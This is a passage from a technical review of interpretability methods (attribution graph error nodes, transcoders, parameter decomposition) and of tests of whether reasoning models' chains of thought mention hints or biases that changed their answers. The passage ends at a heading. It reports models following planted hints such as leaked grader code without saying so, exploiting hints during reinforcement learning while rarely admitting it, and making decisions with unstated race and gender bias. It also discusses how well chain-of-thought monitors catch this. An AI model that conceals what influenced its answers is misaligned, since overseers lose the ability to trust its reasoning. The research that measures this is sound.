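Researchers can also delete the error terms and see what breaks. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which describes an earlier kind of graph. They used separate autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and gave each an error node. To test a circuit (a selection of nodes from the graph), they replaced every node outside it with its average value over many prompts and calculated

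faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score measures success on the task, such as how much more likely the model is to produce the correct form of a verb than an incorrect one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

Removing the error nodes for the residual stream did far more damage than removing those for attention and MLP outputs. This makes sense because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers. An autoencoder that reconstructs the stream without an error term loses anything it has no feature for, whichever layer produced it, while an MLP error covers only what one layer adds.

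Attribution graphs contain only MLP error nodes, but these errors still matter. Without the error nodes, 18L's replacement model matched the original model on only half of the test prompts.

Such damage doesn't prove that the errors contained anything specific, because removing them gives later layers input unlike anything the model normally produces, and that alone may make those layers fail. Marks and colleagues' method for choosing nodes gives better evidence. It estimates how much the answer would change if a node took its value from a contrasting prompt, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. In a circuit for choosing a verb after a relative clause, several error nodes scored high enough to be included. Those errors evidently differed between the two prompts in a way that affected the choice of verb, so they probably held some information about the subject.

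### Smaller errors and better predictions

One might expect that features with smaller reconstruction errors would also give better predictions of a model's behavior. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found little sign of this. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of an autoencoder and removed different subsets of them. Everything else stayed in place, including the reconstruction error. After measuring the model's behavior for 384 subsets, they used 256 of them to fit the formula

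behavior ≈ constant + sum of the effects of the features kept

and used it to predict the other 128. The share of variation that such a formula fails to explain is their measure of how much the features interact. It would be zero if everything downstream were linear.

They then compared six autoencoders at the same point in Gemma-3 1B. For each prompt, they recorded the reconstruction error and how often the formula predicted a change in the wrong direction. The rank correlations between the two were close to zero, at −0.08 for copying text, −0.11 for subject-verb agreement and −0.01 for identifying an indirect object. When an autoencoder rebuilt the activations well, the combined effects of its features were therefore no easier to predict. The interaction measure did correlate with wrong predictions, at 0.27, 0.43 and 0.40, as expected, because both numbers reflect how badly the same formula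 fits.

Interactions were often small. Across 18 combinations of model and behavior, the formula's ranking of the subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.996. But when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 feature directions to its activations, the rank correlation was only 0.59, or 0.78 with the pair terms.

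This is relevant to attribution graphs because they are also additive, apart from the features' thresholds. A graph could therefore miss two features that reinforce each other in the real model, even if its error share were zero.

### When almost every node is an error

Errors are worst on text unlike the transcoder's training data. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malicious software, even though the request was disguised with jumbled letters and random capitals. In the graph, features related to refusal were active where the model began its reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace how the model had recognized the request.

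A graph like this is unlikely to mislead anyone, because the gap is visible. But attempts to trick a model tend to involve unusual text, so the method can fail on the prompts that a safety researcher would most want to understand, even if its average score on ordinary prompts is high.

The gaps described in the rest of this section are harder to notice because they can leave the error share unchanged.

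### Why a multiple-choice answer can look fully explained

Suppose a text mentions an Aunt Sally and later contains the word "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the attribution graph shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer. This connection is correct but not very useful, because anyone could have guessed that the model got the name from the text. It would be more useful to know how the model picked out that word among all the others.

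The answer lies in the attention weights. To decide how much the current position q should take from an earlier position k, an attention head first computes a score,

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions into weights. Attribution graphs take the finished weights as constants. If a head gives option B a weight of 0.9 and option A a weight of 0.02, the graph includes a large contribution from B and a tiny one from A, and nothing about why the weights differ.

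The error share doesn't count this omission. For example, a graph might show the token "B" feeding a feature for saying "B", which feeds the answer. All the influence comes from a token through a feature, so the replacement score is a perfect 1. The graph would look much the same whether the model chose B based on the date of the war's end, a professor's suggestion, or a bias toward the second option. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

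An attribution graph can also make an input look less important than it is. When 18L completes the acronym of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

The extension by Kamath and colleagues explains part of this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and gave typical aunts' names instead.

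In the multiple-choice question, the heads already tended to attend to correct answers, and this tendency became stronger when the context called for choosing an option. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer.

However, their method reintroduces errors when it splits an attention score. It writes each of the two residual streams as a sum of features, a constant and an error, so some of the resulting pairs combine a feature with an error, or two errors. The method also explains each score separately, but softmax makes the attention to each position depend on all the scores, so a head may attend to B largely because the other options scored low. Finding those cases still takes manual inspection.

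The researchers tried two designs that added features for attention alongside the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer. The drawback is that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Suppressed features and wrong labels

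The only features in an attribution graph are active ones, but a model's answer may depend on a feature that was suppressed. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. If Haiku confidently invents a fact about someone, it may be because the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, and by default the graph would have no nodes for them.

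A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it by hand, but finding candidates among tens of millions of inactive features is harder. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then find a feature that was inactive on one prompt if it was active on the other. The same approach would suit the professor's hint, since the questions with and without the hint already form a pair. If the hint worked by suppressing a feature for doubting the answer, only the comparison would reveal it.

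The replacement score also counts every feature as explained, whether its label is right, vague or wrong. In arithmetic, researchers can check a label by testing the feature on every possible two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues found this way that they had made numerous mistakes when labeling features from examples of text. For example, one feature had looked as if it responded to any sum ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect labeling to be less accurate in areas such as refusal, where nobody can test every case.

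Many labels are also too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all of them, but they found none that was. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features in larger transcoders tended to be even more specialized. Researchers therefore group similar features under one name, which makes a diagram readable but probably hides some important differences.

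Automated checks of labels give only limited evidence that the labels are right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with autoencoders whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

A further problem is that no score applies to the simplified diagrams in papers. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the answer these diagrams account for, because they had deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features for recognizing a math problem. A replacement score of 0.61 describes a graph with far more nodes than the few boxes shown in the diagram.

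### Testing whether the mechanism is the model's own

If a transcoder exactly reproduced every MLP output in its training data, its error nodes would be zero on that data. It might still have learned a different function from the MLP's, and could then produce different outputs on unfamiliar text. Perturbing both models is one way to test for this difference.

A feature's influence on another feature in the graph has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is encouraging, but part of the agreement is automatic because Ameisen and colleagues keep attention weights fixed in these experiments. The direct effect of one feature on another is then simple arithmetic with known weights, so the experiment is almost bound to confirm it. As they point out, the real test is whether indirect effects match, where one feature excites a second, which excites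 a third.

They also ran a broader test, in which they made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the activations changed in later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of exactly 0.4. The differences compounded significantly over further layers.

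Larger transcoders leave smaller errors than small ones, but the direction of the effects was slightly less accurate, and the size of the effects was much less accurate after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is related to how the local model handles the rescaling of the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders achieved about the same cosine similarity as cross-layer ones, even though cross-layer transcoders get much better replacement scores. So neither a smaller reconstruction error nor a higher replacement score indicated that the rewritten model would respond to changes as the original does.

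Even these results look somewhat better than they should, because attention was fixed in both models. The test therefore left out any effect a perturbation would have had on where the original model attends.

Many of the published interventions succeeded because they tested a weaker claim. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a whole group of features, often reversing its activity where switching it off would have too little effect. They try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. An experiment like this can show that suppressing the Dallas features pushes the model away from "Austin", but it provides little evidence of how much of the answer came from those features under normal conditions.

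### Methods without a reconstruction error

One way to avoid the errors that come from imitating the MLP is to build the graph from the MLP's own neurons. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so such a graph needs no error nodes. Researchers turned to features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. However, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a paper from the research lab Transluce which argues that neurons give a more economical description than people had thought.

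Circuits made of neurons can still be far too large for a person to read through. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the neurons that seemed to matter most, keeping the top 10 percent in their main results. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so a circuit for one example contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 of them.

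The circuits also varied greatly from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit. When Li and Subramani used whole MLPs and attention heads as the units, the figure was 78 or 89 percent, depending on how they estimated importance. But the circuits made of these larger units were hardly specific to their tasks. With one of the two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

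For whole components, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A graph of neurons has no reconstruction error, but it still leaves some neurons out, and which ones it leaves out depends heavily on the method. The unexplained part consists of the neurons below the cutoff and those above it that nobody has interpreted.

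Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many simple matrices, called subcomponents, and trained a second network to predict which ones matter for each token. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use mattered for a given token. The method covers attention as well as MLPs, so the explanation no longer leaves attention out.

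It does have a remainder, defined by a subtraction much like the one for error nodes:

Δ = W − sum of the subcomponents

Training keeps Δ small and encourages the model to work without it. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effect of removing parts of the model by its loss, which is lower when it predicts text better. The full model had a loss of 2.71. Without Δ, the loss was 2.72, which the original model had reached after about 82 percent of its training. When they also removed every subcomponent that the second network rated as having no importance for the token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Most of the increase therefore comes from removing the subcomponents that the method treats as unimportant, and very little comes from removing Δ.

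The results were more worrying when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging ways to remove unimportant subcomponents, in whole or in part. They measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, so removing certain combinations of subcomponents that each seem unimportant can change the predictions enormously. The researchers would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they argue that it is unreasonable to require complete robustness, because a search for the most damaging removals can exploit random noise in parts of the model that normally do nothing.

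Researchers have also used subcomponents to build attribution graphs, which show how information flows from one subcomponent to another. A transcoder imitates the result of a neuron's nonlinear function and puts the discrepancy into an error node. Parameter decomposition keeps the function as it is in the model, so nothing has to be corrected, but how several subcomponents interact there is still largely unexplained.

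## Testing whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer

Nobody can list everything that influenced a model's answer, so researchers who study what chains of thought omit usually add a known influence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the answer switches to the hinted option, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They usually have another language model, called a judge, do this using written instructions on what counts as a mention. The verbalization rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning is judged to mention the hint.

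The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They added biasing details to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models rarely mentioned these details in their written explanations, even though the details changed their answers.

### Reasoning models and chance switches

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) brought the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint, shown here as they would point to option B:

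| Hint | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user's or professor's opinion that the answer is B |
| Consistency | An earlier turn in which the model supposedly answered B |
| Visual pattern | A small square beside the right option in each worked example, and beside B in the question |
| Metadata | Data tags that list B as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code from an automatic grader that accepts only B |
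| Unethical information | A message that the model has gained unauthorized access and that the answer is B |

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. An independent rerun on Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the original results within error.

These rates include a correction, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and none of its original answers is the hinted one. With the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 switch to some other option. Those 60 can't be due to following the hint. They are spread over two options, so if chance switches are equally likely to land anywhere, about 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are also chance. The hint then accounts for 170 switches. If the reasoning mentions it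 in 34 cases, the raw rate is 34/200, or 17 percent, and the corrected rate is 34/170, or 20 percent. In general, with n options, the raw rate is divided by

1 − (share switching to other options) / ((n − 2) × share switching to the hinted option)

Chen and colleagues also studied models during reinforcement learning that rewarded them for exploiting hints. The models exploited the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

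### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in total. The share of answers that switched to the hinted option, averaged over the six hints, ranged from 20.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

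Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and left out the visual hint, which added no text for a model to cite. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers, and the judge found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate was lowest for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, at 39.7 percent, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, at 89.9 percent. Model size explained very little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

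The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Models acknowledged the hint in 35.5 percent of cases when it was presented as their own earlier answer, 53.9 percent when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4 percent when it was a stolen answer key. They mentioned social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often, possibly because their training encourages them to flag ethical problems. This contradicted Young's expectation that the subtler hints would go unmentioned most often.

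Young didn't correct for chance switches. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness by always selecting the most likely token. But even an irrelevant extra sentence can change an answer when two options are almost equally likely, so some of the 10,276 switches probably had little to do with the hint's content.

The test also misses influences that don't switch the answer. If a hint raises the probability of option B from 10 to 40 percent while C stays ahead, the model still answers C. A hint may also make the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

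### How much goes unmentioned overall

The verbalization rate doesn't show how often a hint worked in the first place. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, combine the two quantities. Their cue-following rate is the share of answers that go along with the hint, or cue. Their verbalized commitment rate is the share of those answers whose chain of thought states a decision to act on it. Then

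unverbalized adoption rate = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

If a model follows the cue in half of its answers, and its reasoning states the decision to do so in 60 percent of those, the rate of answers that follow the cue without saying so is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For a second model that follows the cue in 5 percent of its answers and states the decision in 20 percent of those, the rate is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The second model's rate is a fifth of the first's, even though its reasoning states the decision much less often when it follows the cue.

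The same formula can be applied to Young's data. Each model had 2,490 runs with a text hint (498 questions times five hints). Dividing the number of switched answers by 2,490 and using Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts gives these approximate figures, in percent:

| Model | Answers switched | Verbalization rate | Switched without acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 39.4 | 56.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.5 | 68.3 | 16.7 |
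| Seed-1.6-Flash | 24.6 | 39.7 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.9 | 74.8 | 12.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.2 | 73.1 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 36.1 | 89.9 | 3.6 |

Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest verbalization rate, but QwQ-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have larger remainders because hints change their answers more often. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 verbalize hints at about the same rate, but R1's remainder is twice as large.

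Gema and colleagues developed the formula for FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 prompts that ask for advice or opinions. In one, a user wants arguments for a town hall meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. All but 100 prompts contain a cue about the user's views or expertise. The cue may be a summary, such as a statement that the user is progressive, or raw material, such as old messages that the model has to infer this from. It may appear in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search.

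Across 15 open models, 43 to 58 percent of answers followed the cue, depending on how it was delivered. Every model stated its decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary. Qwen 3.5-9B's verbalized commitment rate for tool cues was 0.87 when the cue was a profile summary and 0.10 when it was a set of emails. Unverbalized adoption was higher for tool output than for user messages on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21.

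Unverbalized adoption depends on both how often a model follows a cue and how often it states its decision to do so. When the cue came from a tool, the two OLMo models rarely stated a decision to act on it, but they also rarely followed it, so their unverbalized adoption stayed low. The GPT-OSS models often followed cues and rarely said so.

"Adoption" may be too strong for some of these cases, because an answer can agree with a cue without being caused by it. Each scenario comes with a cue for either side, so a model that always argued for the same side would agree with half the cues without being influenced by any of them. To limit this, Gema and colleagues count an answer only if the model took no firm position on the same scenario without a cue. But a model may take no position for unrelated reasons. GPT-OSS-120B refused the refugee question outright when there was no cue. The better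 evidence that cues influenced its answers is that it argued for resettlement after a liberal cue and took the conservative side after a conservative one.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether reading the chain of thought helps detect tailoring. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the question and answer improved its AUROC by at most 0.019, to between 0.71 and 0.73. AUROC is the probability of scoring a randomly chosen tailored answer above a randomly chosen untailored one, so guessing would give 0.5. For cues from tools, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

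### What counts as a mention

Suppose a model switches to B and writes that the professor suggested B but that its own careful analysis also led to B. The model has mentioned the hint but denied that it mattered. A test's result can change completely depending on whether researchers count this as a mention.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. Searching for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent. This figure is a little doubtful, since the paper's breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82 percent. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the answers that matched no pattern gave 82.6 percent. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with instructions to check whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7 percent.

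Most of the disagreement came from cases like the professor's. For sycophancy hints, the combined method accepted 97.3 percent of answers and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9 percent. Only the combined method accepted 883 of the answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 accepted two. So either 3 percent or 46 percent of these influences were unverbalized, depending on the method. Qwen3.5-27B also ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, and its remainder in the table above would drop from 16.7 percent to 0.6 percent.

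Young considers both readings defensible. They do serve different purposes. Someone who only wants to know that a suspicious hint was present can settle for a bare mention. But if an unverbalized influence is one that the text doesn't give as a reason, the stricter reading is the right one. The model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. (Whether the omission also makes the reasoning unfaithful is a separate question.)

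Gema and colleagues also require the chain of thought to include a stated intention to adapt the answer to the user's politics, not just a mention of them.

The acknowledgment rate also depends on which text the judge reads. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since a final answer is normally a short reply rather than an account of how the model reached it. But a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

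Some published rates use a different denominator. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models acknowledged hints in 20.7 percent of all prompts that contained one. Because that total includes prompts where the model ignored the hint, and so had less reason to mention it, the rate isn't comparable with Young's 69.7 percent.

Telling models to report hints doesn't solve the problem. When Mehta instructed them to look for hints and state what they found, the acknowledgment rate rose to 100 percent. But in a control experiment with no hints, they were still scored as reporting one 68.2 percent of the time. Some of these may be scoring errors, because the scoring searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply that there were no hints. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow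 the hints.

Gema and colleagues tested a milder instruction, which asked models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. On seven of the 15 models, it narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption between cues in tool output and cues in user messages. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalized adoption rose for cues in user messages.

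### How judge errors shift a rate

Even with a fixed definition, a judge makes mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 switched answers give the hint as a reason. A judge that recognizes 90 percent of these and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the other 700 counts 270 plus 70, so it reports a rate of 34 percent instead of 30. A stricter judge that recognizes 70 percent of the real cases and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the others would report about 22 percent for the same texts.

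The general formula is

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

A judge's errors distort the measured rate most when the true rate is near 0 or 100 percent. With the first judge, a true rate of 5 percent would be measured as 14 percent. A true rate of 95 percent would be measured as 86 percent, so the unverbalized share would appear to be 14 percent instead of 5. Even if a model always gave the hint as its reason, this judge would on average label 10 percent of the influences as unverbalized. Researchers therefore can't use an imperfect judge to show that the unverbalized share is close to zero unless they know the judge's error rates and correct for them.

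Estimating those error rates requires a sample of reliable labels, usually from people. Young had no such labels and compared automated methods only with one another. Gema and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their main judge and had GPT-5.6-Luna score every text again with the same instructions. The two models' agreement on whether the reasoning stated a commitment was 0.751 on AC1, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Unless one verdict was rare, they agreed on roughly 85 percent of the texts. Their agreement on unverbalized adoption was 0.767.

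The judges disagreed systematically. GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated commitments than Claude Haiku 4.5 on every model, though both judges reproduced the main differences between kinds of cue. They could also make the same mistakes. For instance, when Gema and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high, unverbalized adoption fell by between 0.049 and 0.117. The model followed cues about as often as before, but its chains of thought became about six times as long. It may have stated its decisions more often, or the judge may have had more text in which to find something that looked like a commitment.

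Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time, while Young found 74.8 percent. The choice of judge may also explain much of this difference. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies, but a 2026 replication that used the original hints got different results depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgments than Chen and colleagues had, while the older Claude 3 Opus, judging the same texts, produced a figure close to theirs. Nobody has the labels needed to determine which judge was right.

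### Whether models still follow the hints

The test depends on models following hints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test less informative. Later Anthropic system cards stated that the company had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

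The 2026 replication found that this was overstated. All 30 models it tested, including ten from Anthropic, still followed some hints to wrong answers. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, but much more often than "essentially not at all".

The effect depended greatly on the kind of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user's opinion in favor of a wrong option had almost no effect, the visual pattern changed 24 percent of the eligible answers, and leaked grader code had the largest effect. A researcher who tried only user opinions would conclude that the test no longer works.

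Sonnet 4.5 also followed hints much more often when they pointed to the right answer on a question it had previously got wrong. All 30 models acknowledged these correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Studies that use only wrong hints, like Young's and Mehta's, may therefore make models look more open about hints than they are.

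Part of the 34-point gap is an artifact, however. A model that got a question wrong once may get it right the next time without any help, and this would look like an unacknowledged use of the hint. The correction by Chen and colleagues doesn't remove such cases, because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options, while these switches are all to the right answer. Excluding every question that a model could sometimes answer correctly without the hint reduced the median gap to 19 points. The samples were also small. A correct hint could help only on questions the model had got wrong, and on MMLU most of the Claude models had only 14 to 63 of these.

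Many recent models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 blog post, 11 models from six families followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation only about as often as the baseline. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, though its rate of concealing them was about average. GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate but followed simple hints only moderately often.

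Because the hints are so simple, results from the planted-hint test may be weak evidence about influences that take several steps to act on. METR, an AI evaluation organization, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. Copying a suggested letter needs neither, so a model can follow such a hint without writing anything about it.

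When models rarely follow a hint, the verbalization rate is hard to measure, but the share of all answers that switch without acknowledging the hint must still be small. Suppose 10 of 500 answers switch, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in five of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the verbalization rate runs from about 24 to 76 percent. Even if none of the ten had acknowledged the hint, only 2 percent of the 500 answers would have switched without acknowledgment. This limit applies only to the hint the researchers planted and to questions like the ones they asked.

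## Searching for unmentioned biases that nobody planted

A test with planted hints covers only the hints its designers thought of. Ordinary inputs also contain details that may sway a model, such as the name on a résumé, and the model's reasoning may not mention those either.

### Names on résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job candidates. They gave each model the same résumés under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and told it not to discriminate. With short, generic prompts, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the prompts also described a real company, Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Any gaps favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting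 the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason before deciding, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the name on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender on any of them. (With 63 cases, a true mention rate of up to about 5 percent could still produce none.)

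Removing names from résumés may not remove racial bias. When Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymized résumés, open models favored candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than their students' race, but the preference shrank when they neutralized directions in the models' activations that tracked race and gender.

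*Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a post summarizing the work, argues that planted hints are a mild test because models often mention them. One reader objected that the prompts barely described the job, and the reply conceded the point. Explicit prejudice also seems to be a poor warning sign of bias more generally. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias in five models, found that explicitly biased statements were only one of several patterns in the reasoning behind biased answers, and that some of that reasoning was logically correct.

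### Letting a model propose the biases

Karvonen and Marks themselves chose to test for race and gender bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this choice. They sorted a task's inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 inputs, without seeing any of the decisions, and proposed concepts that might affect a decision, such as the tone of an application.

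For each concept, o3 also writes instructions for making it more or less prominent. Another model follows them to produce two versions of each input, and the model under test makes a decision for each. A judge model then checks whether the reasoning cites the concept as a factor in the decision.

A concept drops out if the model cites it in more than 30 percent of its responses to the original inputs, or in more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped between versions. A remaining concept counts as an unverbalized bias only if its effect is statistically significant.

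### A worked example

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and a casual version, with these invented results:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 600 | 70 |
| Formal version rejected | 30 | 300 |

The model approves 670 formal applications and 630 casual ones, so the effect of tone is 4 percentage points. McNemar's test looks only at the 100 flipped pairs. If tone made no difference, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, and the split should be close to 50 and 50. The test statistic is

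(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

An imbalance this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100,000. But a search that tests 100 concepts has 100 chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by 100, giving 0.0005. The probability for tone is still well below that. If the reasoning cites tone in 20 of the 100 flipped pairs, the rate is below the 30 percent cutoff and tone counts as an unverbalized bias.

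To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues start with a small batch of inputs and gradually add more. They stop early when the evidence is strong enough or a concept has almost no chance of becoming significant.

### What the search found

They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The tasks were hiring, with 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications, and university admissions, with 1,500 synthetic applications. The main results were:

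| Task | The model favored | Models (of 7) | Largest effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Candidates with signs of being Black | 5 | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 2.8 |
| Loans | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Error-free English | 3 | 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 4.4 |
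| Admissions | Women | 3 | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 | 5.8 |

Arcuschin and colleagues count 52 biases, with effects from 1.5 to 6.0 points and an average of 3.4. This count includes different versions of the same concept. For example, Claude's six hiring biases are four versions of gender and two of race. Of the 52, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favor women or minorities. The other six concern Spanish, error-free English and formal tone.

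In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved him. Across all the pairs, changing the ethnicity shifted the approval rate by 6.0 points, and Claude's reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

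### The religion case

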